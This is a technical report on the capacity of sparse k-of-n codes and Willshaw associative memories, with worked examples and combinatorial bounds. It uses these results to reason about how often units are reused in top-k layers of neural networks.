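# Storage capacity of k-of-n sparse codes, and what it predicts about unit reuse in top-k layers

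## Codes with k of n units active, and three meanings of capacity

A sparse code represents each thing by switching on a few units out of a large population. Neuroscientists study such codes because only a small fraction of the neurons in the cortex seems to be strongly active at any moment. Memory theorists study them because a network can store far more sparse patterns than dense ones. From 1969 on, they calculated how many sparse patterns a network can hold before recall starts to fail. Some recent neural networks, including language models, contain layers that keep only their k strongest units on for each input, and researchers trying to interpret these networks want to know whether each unit will stand for one thing or for many. The earlier results bear on that question, but less directly than they seem to, because "capacity" can mean three different quantities.

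### Units, patterns and overlap

A unit, or neuron, is one element of a layer or a code. In most of the theory a unit is either on (1) or off (0), and the state of all n units at one moment is a binary pattern. A k-of-n code is a binary pattern with exactly k units on, and the fraction f = k/n is its coding level. With six units and k = 2, there are 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 possible patterns, because unit 1 can pair with any of the five others, unit 2 with any of the four after it, and so on.

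The overlap of two patterns is the number of active units they share. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, compute it as a dot product, multiplying the two patterns position by position and adding the results. In their example, two patterns, each with 4 of 40 units on, have an overlap of 3. Two patterns match if their overlap reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold tolerates more noise but also allows more false matches.

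Two unrelated patterns share k²/n active units by chance on average, because each of the k units in one has probability k/n of being on in the other. For six units and k = 2, the average is 4/6. Of the fifteen possible patterns, one shares both units with {1,2}, eight share one and six share none, which gives the same average, 10/15.

### A memory of 36 connections

An associative memory is a network that stores patterns in its connections and returns one when given that pattern, part of it, or the pattern paired with it. Willshaw's doctoral thesis, *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971), defined the idea by analogy with classical conditioning, in which the information and its address are stored together and the address alone later retrieves the information. The simplest version has on/off connections and is called the Willshaw net, after Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins's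 *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969).

A small network has six input units, numbered 1 to 6, and six output units, lettered a to f, with a connection from every input to every output. All 36 connections are initially off. To store a pair of patterns, the network activates both and switches on every connection between active units; a connection that is already on stays on. This is a simple form of the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Suppose the network stores four pairs: {1,2} with {a,b}, {3,4} with {c,d}, {1,3} with {c,e}, and {2,5} with {c,f}. Each pair uses four connections, but the second and third pairs share the one from 3 to c, so 15 end up on.

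| Input unit | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To recall an output pattern, we add up the rows of the active input units and switch on every output unit whose total reaches a threshold, here 2. For {3,4} the totals are 2 for c, 2 for d and 1 for e, so c and d come on, which is correct. The inputs {1,3} and {2,5} also recall their stored outputs exactly. But {1,2} gives totals of 2 for a, b and c, so c comes on even though no stored pair joins {1,2} with c. Storing the third pair switched on the connection from 1 to c, and storing the fourth switched on the one from 2 to c. Unit c is a spurious unit, one that comes on in recall though it is not in the stored pattern. All the recalls were correct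 before the fourth pair was stored.

The load, p, is the fraction of connections that are on, here 15/36 or about 0.42. Much of the storage theory is about how fast the load rises as patterns are stored, and how often such accidents then happen. The example pairs each pattern with a different one, which Sacouto and Wichert (2023) call hetero-association in *Competitive Learning to Generate Sparse Representations for Associative Memory*. If each pattern is instead paired with itself (auto-association), the same net can fill in a whole pattern from a fragment.

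The connection from 3 to c is part of the record of two pairs. Willshaw called a store distributed when its connections are shared in this way, whereas each location in a local store holds only one message. The interpretability question is whether *units* serve several purposes, which is a separate matter.

### The top-k layer

A top-k layer computes a number for each unit, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

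yᵢ = g(xᵢ) if xᵢ ≥ τₖ(x), and yᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Here xᵢ is the input to unit i, τₖ(x) is the k-th largest input, and g is a simple function applied to each unit separately, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, used this rule in the hidden layer of a network that learns to reproduce its input. More recently, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used it in the feed-forward blocks of a small language model and kept 8 of 8,192 units active.

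The units that stay on in a top-k layer form a k-of-n code, or one with slightly fewer active units if a ReLU zeroes some of the k. Calculations with binary codes describe which units are on but ignore how strongly each is active.

Two settings illustrate how the numbers behave. The first, n = 1,000 with k = 10, has a coding level of 1%. Its k is close to log₂ n, which is about the density at which associative memories with on/off connections do best. The second, n = 1,024 with k = 64, has a coding level of 6.25% and comes from a language model in *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025). The widths are nearly the same, but two random patterns share 0.1 active units on average in the first setting and 4 in the second.

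### Items and features

An item is a whole pattern, everything that is on in the layer at one moment. A feature is one component of what the pattern represents: a property of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. The word has no settled definition; Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three and held only loosely to the one they preferred. The set of c units that stand for one feature is its feature code. If c = 1 and no other feature uses the unit, the unit is dedicated to that feature. A unit that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" for the arrangement in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, at the price of interference between them. (Monosemantic units need not be dedicated in the strict sense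 of one unit per feature. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, point out that even a "local" code may give an item several neurons, as long as no neuron serves two items.)

Unit reuse, r, is the average number of codes a unit belongs to. If F features each use c of the n units, r = Fc/n. The same average computed for items can be very different in the same layer.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, compares codes using coloured shapes, an example he took from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, so sixteen possible objects. A local code uses sixteen units, one per object. A compositional code uses eight, four for colours and four for shapes, and represents a red square by switching on "red" and "square". A dense code uses only four, since four on/off units have sixteen states. The compositional code is a 2-of-8 code with sixteen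 items, so each unit takes part in 16 × 2/8 = 4 items. It has eight features with one unit each, so each unit takes part in exactly one feature. The "red" unit is therefore monosemantic even though it is on for four objects.

Confusing these two counts is the most common error in applying the storage results. If a memory of a certain size holds thousands of patterns and each unit takes part in dozens of them, it doesn't follow that each unit in a top-k layer of that size must have dozens of meanings. The patterns are items, and the calculation doesn't specify what the units represent. In the classical theory the units represent nothing, because the theorist draws the patterns at random. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) makes the same point about brains. A code built from random subsets can be as sparse as one built from meaningful features, but it only lets a reader identify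 which item is present, while a code built from features also shows how two items are alike.

### Three questions that share a name

Földiák's chapter also has a table that compares local, sparse and dense codes. Three of its columns roughly correspond to the three meanings of capacity.

| Földiák's ratings | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct states the code can represent | very low | high | very high |
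| Patterns an associative memory can store | limited | high | low |
| Items the layer can show at once | unlimited | several | one |

No kind of code ranks first in every row, so saying that sparse codes have "high capacity" means little without specifying the row.

Representational capacity is the number of codes that a reader can tell apart. It depends only on the units, not on anything stored. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ distinct patterns. Many of these differ in only one active unit, so requiring a margin for noise lowers the number, but it remains very large.

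Pattern capacity, M, is the number of patterns that a given set of connections can store and still recall to a stated standard. (Information capacity is the number of recoverable bits per connection.) Foldiak and Endres note that pattern capacity cannot exceed representational capacity, since no memory can attach different outputs to states it cannot distinguish. For sparse codes, the connections set a much lower limit. A thousand inputs and a thousand outputs have a million on/off connections between them, which can hold at most a million bits. Singling out one pattern among 2.6 × 10²³ takes about 78 bits, so no storage rule could fit more than about 13,000 arbitrary patterns into those connections. A Willshaw net stores roughly 7,000 if about one spurious unit per recall is acceptable. Both figures are about nineteen orders of magnitude below the number of codes.

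Capacity can also mean the number of features that can be read from a single layer when several are present together, which is the meaning that matters for the interpretability question. Suppose each feature in the six-unit example has two units, so that the fifteen patterns stand for fifteen features. If only one feature is ever present, reading it is trivial. If {1,2} and {3,4} are present together, units 1, 2, 3 and 4 are on, so {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4} look present as well. Földiák calls these "ghost" items. For features, this report uses the term false reading, meaning a feature read as present because other features have switched on all its units. A top-2 layer could not reach this state, since it allows only two active units, but it can give each feature one unit and show any two of six features without ambiguity. The same fifteen patterns can therefore represent fifteen features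 one at a time or six features two at a time.

The same tradeoff holds at n = 1,000 and k = 10. Let s be the number of features present at once. If s is 10, each feature has on average one active unit, and the layer has room for 1,000 features, each with a dedicated unit. If s is 1, a feature can use all ten active units, so the number of possible features is the number of distinct codes, about 10²³. For values of s in between, the number of features depends on s and on how many false readings are tolerable. The number of features therefore can't be determined without specifying s, which neither representational capacity nor pattern capacity takes into account.

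The three quantities also grow differently with n. *Distributed Representations Enable Robust Multi-Timescale Symbolic Computation in Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) treats a special k-of-n code, in which the units are divided into k blocks with one unit active in each. The number of such codes that one can draw at random before two of them overlap too much grows exponentially with n. The number of patterns that a fully connected memory can store grows at most as n², the number of its connections. If each code has its own dedicated unit, the number of codes grows only as n. Olah's account of features agrees at the two extremes. Units that hold m bits can represent only m features if the features combine freely, but exponentially many items if the items never combine. Sparse features, of which only a few occur together, lie between the two.

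Predicting unit reuse from these definitions takes several steps, each using a number from the one before. We first count the codes and calculate how often random ones overlap. We then set a standard of recall, without which M has no meaning, and compute how many patterns a Willshaw net stores. Next, we determine whether the limit comes from the on/off storage rule or would remain under a better one. We then allow several features to be active at once, in which case the main constraint is crowding among the k active units rather than load on the connections. Finally, we compare the results with trained networks, which learn their codes and so may not follow a calculation for random ones.

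## Counting the codes that can be told apart

The number of different k-of-n codes is the number of ways to choose k units out of n, which is the binomial coefficient

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!).

For 10 of 1,000 units this gives the 2.6 × 10²³ codes already mentioned. For 64 of 1,024 it gives about 2³⁴¹, a number with 103 digits. If any set of units could be on, 1,024 units would have 2¹⁰²⁴ states, so allowing only 64 loses about two-thirds of the bits. Ahmad and Hawkins consider this loss meaningless in practice, because the remaining codes still outnumber anything a layer could need to represent.

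The count includes codes that are nearly identical. Swapping one of the ten active units in a 10-of-1,000 code for one of the 990 inactive ones produces 9,900 other codes, each of which shares nine units with the original. A 64-of-1,024 code has 61,440 such neighbours. If noise switches off one unit of a 10-of-1,000 code, the remaining nine fit 991 different codes, and no reader can work out which of them was there. A layer that uses all its codes therefore cannot tolerate a single fault. To tolerate faults, it must use only codes that differ from each other by some minimum number of units, and the number of codes it can use depends on that minimum.

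### How much two random codes overlap

Fix one code and draw a second at random. To share exactly b units with the first, the second must take b units from the first code's k and the other k − b from the n − k units outside it. Dividing the number of ways to do this by the number of all codes gives

P(overlap = b) = C(k, b) · C(n − k, k − b) / C(n, k),

which statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution. Its mean is k²/n, or 0.1 and 4 in the two settings.

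| Units shared | 10 of 1,000 | 64 of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.4% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 0.0001% | 20.8% |
| half or more | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 4 × 10²⁴ |

Going from b shared units to b + 1 multiplies the chance of that overlap by (k − b)² / ((b + 1)(n − 2k + b + 1)). For codes with 10 of 1,000 units active, the first four shared units divide the chance by about 10, 24, 46 and 80 in turn. For 64 of 1,024, the factor stays above 1 until the overlap reaches four, which is therefore the most likely overlap. In that case 82% of pairs share between two and six units, 4% share eight or more, and one pair in 2.4 million shares sixteen or more.

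In the last row, the codes that overlap more on average are much less likely to overlap by half. Half of 10 is only five units, but half of 64 is 32, and each additional match required multiplies the chance by another small factor. Ahmad and Hawkins found the same effect with n fixed at 1,024. Two random codes of 4 units share two or more once in 14,587 draws, while two codes of 20 units share ten or more less than once in 10¹³.

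These chances limit how many codes we can draw at random before two of them are likely to share half their units. M codes form about M²/2 pairs, so such a pair is likely once M²/2 times the chance reaches one. This takes about 16,000 codes in the first setting and about 3 trillion in the second.

All of this assumes that every unit is equally likely to be on, but in a trained top-k layer some units are on far more often than others. If unit i is on for a fraction pᵢ of the inputs, two independent inputs share Σpᵢ² active units on average. This average is k²/n when all the pᵢ are equal and larger otherwise. If half of the 1,024 units never came on and the rest were on equally often, the average overlap would double from 4 to 8.

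Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, applied the overlap formula to image and speech classifiers with top-k layers. They tried to even out the use of units by "boosting". The layer keeps a running average of how often each unit has been among the winners. When it picks the next winners, it scales up the activation of units that have won less often than the target rate of k/n and scales down the others. On handwritten digits with added noise, the smaller of their two sparse networks classified about 100,300 images correctly across all noise levels, against 74,600 for its dense counterpart. The larger sparse network classified 103,800 correctly, against 97,000 for its dense counterpart. On clean images, both dense networks did slightly better than their sparse counterparts. The sparse networks also had most of their connections removed, so the comparison does not isolate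 the effect of low overlap.

### The packing bound

Random drawing is a poor way to fill the space, so it is worth asking how many codes a perfect choice could fit in. Suppose that each code has c units and that no two codes may share more than t. Then no group of t + 1 units can lie in two codes, since those codes would share all t + 1. Each code uses up C(c, t + 1) such groups, and the layer has only C(n, t + 1) of them, so the number of codes M satisfies

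M ≤ C(n, t + 1) / C(c, t + 1).

Suppose there are seven units, each code uses three, and any two codes share at most one. No pair of units can then appear in two codes. There are 21 pairs and each code contains three, so at most seven codes fit. Numbering the units from 0 to 6, the triples {0,1,3}, {1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {0,4,5}, {1,5,6} and {0,2,6} reach this limit. Every pair of units occurs in exactly one triple, and every unit belongs to three. The example appears in *Token graphs of stars* (Acosta Troncoso, Hernández-Cruz and Trujillo-Negrete, 2026), where the packing problem arises in a study of how tokens can move around a graph.

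Coding theorists have studied the same problem for decades under the name "constant-weight codes", where the weight is the number of ones in a pattern. They usually measure separation by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. This is equivalent to measuring overlap, because two codes with c active units each, b of them shared, are at distance 2(c − b).

Their Johnson bound tightens the packing bound by counting one unit at a time and rounding down at each step. Take all the codes that contain one particular unit and delete that unit from them. What remains is a set of codes of c − 1 units, chosen from n − 1, in which any two share at most t − 1. So if M(n, c, t) is the largest possible number of codes, no unit can lie in more than M(n − 1, c − 1, t − 1) of them. Adding up over all n units counts each code c times, which gives

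M(n, c, t) ≤ ⌊(n/c) · M(n − 1, c − 1, t − 1)⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. With eight units, three per code and at most one shared by any two codes, the packing bound is 9 and the Johnson bound is 8. A set of eight such codes exists, so the Johnson bound is exact here. The inner term, M(n − 1, c − 1, t − 1), is also an upper bound on the number of codes that can use any one unit. When t = 1, it equals (n − 1)/(c − 1), rounded down, because codes that share one unit can't share another, so each needs c − 1 other units of its own.

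The maximum number of codes is often smaller than the Johnson bound. If each code uses six of ten units and any two share at most four, the bound is 41 codes, but the true maximum is 30. For codes that use five of thirteen units, with at most three shared, Acosta Troncoso and colleagues report only that the maximum lies between 123 and 129.

The overlap distribution gives a lower bound on how many codes can be chosen so that no two share more than t units. Suppose we pick codes one at a time, and after each pick discard every code that shares more than t units with it. The number of picks is at least one divided by the chance that two random codes share more than t units. *Exponential decay of intersection volume with applications on list-decodability* (2021) credits this bound to Levenshtein in 1971 and improves it by a factor proportional to n, for codes whose weight and separation are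 fixed fractions of n. For 10 of 1,000 units with at most four shared, Levenshtein's bound guarantees about 130 million codes, and the packing bound allows 33 billion. If codes are drawn at random instead, about 16,000 are enough to expect a pair that shares more than four units. For 64 of 1,024 with fewer than half shared, the two bounds are 4 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10⁴², and the exact maximum is unknown.

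### 87,296 codes on 1,024 units

The exact maximum is known for one larger case, with 1,024 units and codes of four units each, where any two codes share at most one unit. The layer has 523,776 pairs of units, and each code uses six that no other code can use, so at most 87,296 codes fit.

A construction from geometry reaches this limit. Since 1,024 = 4⁵, each unit can have its own label of five symbols, each taken from a set of four. The four symbols can be treated as the field of four elements, in which adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing (except by zero) always give one of the four. The labels are then points in a five-dimensional space over this field. The line through two distinct points p and q consists of the points p + x(q − p), where x takes each of the four values, so every line has exactly four points. Two points determine a line, so two different lines meet in at most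 one point.

If each line is a code, every pair of units lies in exactly one code. Each code contains six of the 523,776 pairs, so there are 87,296 codes. The lines through any given unit divide the other 1,023 units into groups of three, so each unit belongs to 341 codes.

These codes withstand faults well. If two of the four units fail, the remaining two still identify the code. If a wrong unit replaces a right one, the true code still matches in three units and any other code in at most two. A random set of the same size, 87,296 codes, does worse. Any two random codes have a 1 in 14,587 chance of sharing two or more units, so each code would overlap that much with about six others on average.

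Loosening the limit on overlap raises the number of codes and the reuse together:

| Units that two codes may share | Largest number of 4-of-1,024 codes | Codes per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 1 |
| 1 | 87,296 | 341 |
| 2 | 44,608,256 | 174,251 |
| 3 | 45,545,029,376 | 177,910,271 |

All four rows are exact. The third relies on a theorem of Hanani, which Acosta Troncoso and colleagues cite. By this theorem, the largest set of four-unit codes in which any two share at most two units reaches the packing bound if n leaves a remainder of 2 or 4 when divided by 6, and 1,024 leaves 4.

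With k = 1 there are 1,024 codes with no overlap and no reuse, but losing a unit destroys its code. Giving each code four dedicated units restores fault tolerance but allows only 256 codes, as the first row of the table shows. Letting any two codes share one unit multiplies both the number of codes and the reuse by 341, since r = Mc/n and c and n have not changed.

Codes can therefore be well separated and still reuse units heavily. A limit on overlap restricts how many units two codes can share, but one unit can still belong to hundreds of codes. The count does not force a layer to reuse units, however. Reuse is unavoidable only when the layer has to hold more than n/c codes, and the combinatorics do not determine how many codes a network will need or how large they will be. The figure of 87,296 also applies only to codes read one at a time.

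### One active unit per cluster

A simpler design is the block code already described, with one active unit in each of c blocks, or clusters, of ℓ = n/c units. Gripon and Berrou (2011) built an associative memory this way in *Sparse neural networks with large learning diversity*. Each message is a string of c symbols, and each symbol selects one unit in its cluster. With four clusters of 256 units, a symbol is one byte and a message is 32 bits. This gives 256⁴ codes, about 4.3 billion, or 9% of all 4-of-1,024 codes. The average overlap of two random codes is still k²/n.

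A single cluster is the weakest constant-weight code, with weight 1 and no overlap, but it is easy to read because the unit with the strongest input wins. Yao, Gripon and Rabbat (2013) point out in *A Massively Parallel Associative Memory Based on Sparse Neural Networks* that such a network needs no global threshold, because each cluster picks its own winner. Combining clusters provides the separation. If the first two symbols are free and a suitable formula computes the other two from them, there are 65,536 codes, any two of which share at most one unit. That is three-quarters as many as the lines give, and each unit belongs to 256 codes.

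Gripon and Berrou's network stores whatever messages arrive, without this restriction, using the same on/off rule as the Willshaw net. They introduced the clusters because connections from different messages would otherwise quickly combine into patterns that nobody stored. Clusters make this rarer but do not prevent it. In their example, each of five clusters stands for one letter position in a word. A network that has stored "brain", "grade" and "gamin" also recognises "grain", because those three words together switched on every connection it needs.

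Clustering changes storage capacity by only a constant factor when about log n units are active. Gripon, Heusel and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* that the clustered network, the Willshaw net and a third design, due to Amari, all store on the order of n²/(log n)² patterns in this case. Hobson and Austin (2011), in *Improved Storage Capacity in Correlation Matrix Memories Storing Fixed Weight Codes*, kept the unclustered form and chose the codes more carefully. They report a better storage capacity when a memory with on/off connections is adapted to codes from an algorithm by Baum and colleagues. An ordinary top-k layer uses neither approach, because it picks its winners across the whole layer and training decides which sets of units are active together.

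### What a perfect reader would need

Taking 87,296 or 33 billion as a layer's capacity assumes a perfect reader that holds the full list of valid codes, compares the current pattern with each and picks the best match. Gripon and Rabbat (2013), in *Maximum Likelihood Associative Memories*, studied a memory of this kind, which makes the fewest errors that any memory could. Even this memory can fail when the input matches several stored codes equally well. If it holds all the four-letter words of English and receives "hea" with the last letter missing, it can only guess among words such as "head", "heap" and "heat".

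For random messages of c symbols with r of them missing, they found that such a memory can hold about 2P · ℓ^(c−r) messages, where P is the acceptable error rate. With four clusters of 256, one missing symbol and a 1% error rate, that is about 335,000 messages. Gripon and Berrou's error formula gives about 2,300 for a clustered network of the same shape.

A better way of reading the network could not close that gap, because its connections cannot store that many messages. Four clusters of 256 units have 393,216 on/off connections between them, each storing at most one bit, while 335,000 random 32-bit messages take at least about 5 million bits even if their order does not matter. Gripon and Rabbat derive this minimum by counting the possible sets of M messages chosen from N, which gives log₂ C(N, M) bits.

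By the same formula, the earlier ceiling of 13,000 arbitrary patterns for a million connections rises to about 15,000 if the memory has to retain only which 10-of-1,000 codes belong to the set, without pairing each with its own cue. Real networks need more memory than the formula's minimum. In three configurations that Gripon and Rabbat simulated at a 1% error rate, clustered networks used between 1.3 and 6.8 times the minimum. Hopfield networks, an older type of associative memory with graded connections, used between 16 and 111 times the minimum.

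The largest capacity figures in the literature on sparse codes assume a perfect reader, one that can check a pattern against a full list of the stored codes. Ahmad and Hawkins calculate that with 1,024 units, 21 of them on, and a match threshold of 14, such a reader could store a billion codes and mistake a random pattern for one of them less than once in 10¹² trials. The calculation is sound, but the list would take more than 10¹¹ bits. A layer of 1,024 units connected to itself has about a million connections, so if each connection is on/off and stores one bit, the list is about 100,000 times too large to fit.

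A designed set doesn't have to be stored as a list, since arithmetic can generate its 87,296 lines when needed, but their meanings still have to be attached. The direct way is to give each code its own readout unit, connected to the code's four units. That takes 87,296 readout units and 349,184 connections. Units in the smaller layer are still heavily reused, but this method adds a second layer, 85 times as large, in which each unit is dedicated to one code.

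A network can also decode its own codes if its designer can choose them. In 2019 Chaudhuri and Fiete proved that a Hopfield-type network can have a number of stable states that grows exponentially with its size, and can recover each one from a corrupted version. An ordinary Hopfield network stores only about as many arbitrary patterns as it has units. The exponentially many states must follow from how the network is built, because its connections could not store that many randomly chosen patterns.

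## Working out how many patterns a Willshaw net stores

Most memories have to store whatever patterns arrive, so the patterns can't be arranged as neatly as the lines of a finite geometry. At the end of the 1960s, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins worked out how many arbitrary patterns a set of on/off connections can store before recall goes wrong. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra, and the number of patterns per unit follows directly from the result.

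### From the hologram to a grid of switches

A hologram is a photographic plate that records how two beams of light interfere. Shining one beam on the plate recreates the other, and each part of the plate stores some information about the whole scene. This distributed storage appealed to people who thought about memory, because local damage to the brain did not seem to erase particular memories. In their 1969 paper, Willshaw and colleagues claimed that other devices can improve on the features that make the hologram attractive.

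The group had started with the Holophone, a device that does for signals in time what a hologram does for images. Its recall was poor when it had to complete a stored segment of random noise from a fragment. It also had to analyse frequencies, which made it unlikely to exist in the nervous system. In his thesis, Willshaw set out to find a simpler device that would share its storage among many messages, survive damage, and come close to the best performance that information theory allows.

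His first replacement used cards with pinholes. Light passes through card A and then card B onto a third card, C, and each ray marks where to punch a hole in C. If A has two pinholes and B has three, C gets up to six. Shining light back through C and B recalls A. If C has six holes, eighteen rays reach the screen. Six retrace their old paths, three to each of A's two pinhole positions. The other twelve land elsewhere, with fewer than three at any point, so a detector with a threshold of three reproduces A.

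The Willshaw net replaces the cards with a grid of input lines crossed by output lines. The switches at the crossings are the connections of the earlier six-by-six example. Such a grid can also recall an output from part of its cue. Suppose a grid with eight input lines and eight output lines stores one pair, input {2,5,7} with output {1,4,8}. If the threshold is lowered from three to two, pulses on input lines 2 and 5 alone activate output lines 1, 4 and 8.

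The net now stores a second pair, {2,5,6} with {1,3,6}. The full cue {2,5,7} still recalls {1,4,8}, because lines 3 and 6 receive only two pulses. The partial cue {2,5} belongs to both stored cues, so it now turns on lines 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

### Load, errors and the ln 2

The derivation assumes a square net with n input units and n output units, with k units active in each input pattern and k in each output pattern. It also assumes that the input-output pairs are chosen at random, independently of each other. McClelland's *Resource Requirements of Standard and Programmable Nets* gives a careful version of the same derivation.

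One pair switches on k² of the n² connections, so it leaves a given connection off with probability 1 − k²/n². After M independent pairs, the fraction of connections that are on, the load, is

p = 1 − (1 − k²/n²)^M ≈ 1 − e^(−Mk²/n²).

Solving for M gives the number of pairs that produces a given load:

M = (n/k)² · ln(1/(1 − p)).

The recall threshold is k. Every correct unit reaches it because storage switched on all k of its connections to the cue, so the only possible errors are wrong units turning on. A wrong unit turns on if all k of its connections to the cue are on. If those connections are independent, the chance is p^k, and with n − k wrong units the expected number that turn on is (n − k)p^k.

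The usual standard of recall allows one spurious unit per recall on average. Writing n for n − k, which hardly differs from it, the condition is np^k = 1, or

k = log₂ n / log₂(1/p).

What load should one aim for? A heavier load means more pairs, but it also makes accidents more likely, so each pattern needs more active units to guard against them, and each pair then uses up more connections. Counting information settles the matter. An output pattern with k of n units on carries roughly k·log₂ n bits when n is very large. Multiplying by M, dividing by the n² connections and substituting for k leaves

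bits per connection = ln(1/(1 − p)) · log₂(1/p).

The first factor grows with the load and the second shrinks. The product does not change if p and 1 − p trade places, and it peaks at p = 1/2, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69. At that point the other two formulas become

k = log₂ n and M = ln 2 · (n/k)².

The information stays above half its maximum for any load between 0.1 and 0.9. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, in *Memory capacity of networks with stochastic binary synapses*, obtained the same curve for a net whose outputs feed back to its inputs. They required that a given stored pattern be an exact resting state of the net, with a probability approaching one as the net grows.

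For n = 1,000 and k = 10, the formulas give M = 0.693 × 100² = 6,931 pairs, and the expected number of spurious units is 990/2¹⁰, or 0.97. A million on/off connections can store at most 13,000 arbitrary patterns, so 6,931 is a little over half the maximum. The figure of 0.69 bits per connection is a limit for very large nets. For 1,024 lines with ten active, Willshaw's correction lowers it to about 0.53.

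McClelland compares this with a local code, in which each pattern has one input unit to itself. That code holds exactly 1,000 pairs in the same million connections, so distributing the input over ten units multiplies the number of pairs by about seven.

### Sixty-nine patterns per unit

M pairs with k active units each make Mk activations on either side of the net. Spread over n units, they come to

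r = Mk/n = ln 2 · n/k

patterns per unit at capacity, which for n = 1,000 and k = 10 is 69.

The same number follows from looking at one output unit and its 1,000 incoming connections. Each pattern that includes the unit switches on ten of them at random, so about half are on after 69 patterns. Reusing the unit in more patterns turns on more of its connections, and the net reaches capacity when half of each unit's connections are on. Individual connections are reused much less than units. At half load, 50% of them belong to no stored pair, 35% to exactly one and 15% to two or more. A unit can serve 69 patterns because each pattern uses a different set of ten connections.

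At capacity, sparser codes reuse each unit more. As k shrinks, the number of patterns that fit grows as 1/k², while the number of units per pattern falls only in proportion to k, so the number of patterns that share each unit grows as 1/k.

More units could remove the reuse. McClelland describes a net with one hidden unit per pair, connected to that pair's ten input units and ten output units. For 6,931 pairs, this takes 6,931 hidden units and only about 139,000 connections, far fewer than the Willshaw net's million. But he notes that the net saves connections only once it is wired exactly right. A designer who did not know the pairs in advance would need a unit for every possible pair, an astronomical number. Recording where the 139,000 connections go, at about ten bits each, would itself take some 1.4 million bits. The Willshaw net needs no such plan because it already has every possible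 connection, and storing a pair only sets their switches.

Neuroscientists working on the net call the number of patterns that include a unit its "unit usage", and it varies. When patterns are random, about 95% of the units in the example take part in between 53 and 86 of them. Graham and Willshaw, in *Capacity and Information Efficiency of a Brain-like Associative Net*, use the exact relation. If an output unit belongs to r stored patterns, each of its connections is on with probability

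1 − (1 − k/n)^r.

A unit that belongs to 53 patterns has 41% of its connections on, and a random cue turns it on by mistake about once in 6,900 recalls. For a unit in 86 patterns, the figures are 58% and about once in 240. Units in many patterns therefore add more errors than units in few patterns prevent.

The formula p^k assumes that a wrong unit's k connections are independent. They all end on the same unit, however, so they are all more likely to be on if that unit appears in many stored patterns. Averaging over how often units are used raises the expected number of spurious units at 6,931 pairs from 0.97 to about 1.3. This correction is small for ten active units, and the net reaches the standard of one spurious unit slightly earlier, at about 6,650 pairs.

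### Sixty-four active units of 1,024

At n = 1,024 and k = 64, half load comes after

M = ln 2 × 16² ≈ 177

pairs, and each unit takes part in about 11 of them. The net is nowhere near making mistakes at this point. A wrong unit would need all 64 of its connections to the cue on, which at half load practically never happens. It makes sense to keep storing until one spurious unit per recall is expected, and p^k puts that at a load of 90%, after about 580 pairs. Each unit then takes part in about 36.

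The independence assumption overestimates capacity by more when 64 units are active. Averaging over unit usage, as Graham and Willshaw do, lowers the limit from 580 patterns to just under 490.

Either way, the net holds fewer pairs than it has units, while a local code with one input unit per pair would hold 1,024. Although there are 2³⁴¹ possible codes, capacity is low because each stored pair switches on 4,096 of the million connections, compared with 100 in the sparser setting. Even at 580 pairs, the net holds only about 0.19 bits per connection.

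The poor result comes from the ratio n/k, not from k = 64. *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* (2017), a survey, cites experiments in which a net of 4,096 units with about 64 active stored up to 7,000 patterns and recalled them from noisy cues. The simple formula gives about 8,600 for clean cues. Making the layer four times wider with k fixed multiplies the capacity by about fifteen.

### What happens to an overfull net

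In the Willshaw net, storage only ever switches connections on, so a net that keeps storing pairs must fill up. For n = 1,000 and k = 10:

| Pairs stored | Load | Correct units on | Wrong units on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,466 | 29% | 10 | under 0.01 |
| 6,931 | 50% | 10 | about 1 |
| 13,863 | 75% | 10 | about 56 |
| 27,726 | 94% | 10 | about 520 |

A net filled to half its capacity has nearly perfect recall. At twice its capacity, it switches on 56 wrong units along with the ten correct ones. The correct units never drop out, and the errors affect the oldest and newest stored pairs alike. As more pairs are stored, every connection eventually turns on, and any cue then switches on the whole output layer. Willshaw describes the equivalent for his pinhole device, a card that consists entirely of pinholes.

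Keeping only the ten strongest output units, as a top-k layer would, does not help here. With a clean cue, the wrong units that come on have the same total as the correct ones, ten, so ranking cannot separate them. Dubreuil and colleagues conclude that a brain that keeps learning also needs a rule for weakening connections, because a rule that only strengthens them eventually leaves nothing retrievable.

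Damage to the net also reduces its capacity. If some switched-on connections fail, correct units no longer reach a total of k, so the threshold has to be lowered, and wrong units pass it more easily. Willshaw calculated the effect for a net with a million lines each way. Undamaged, it holds about 2 billion pairs with 17 active lines per pattern. To tolerate the random loss of one in ten switched-on connections, it needs 31 active lines and a load of only 30%, and it holds about 370 million pairs. The net can therefore have the tolerance of damage that had made the hologram attractive, but with roughly four-fifths less capacity.

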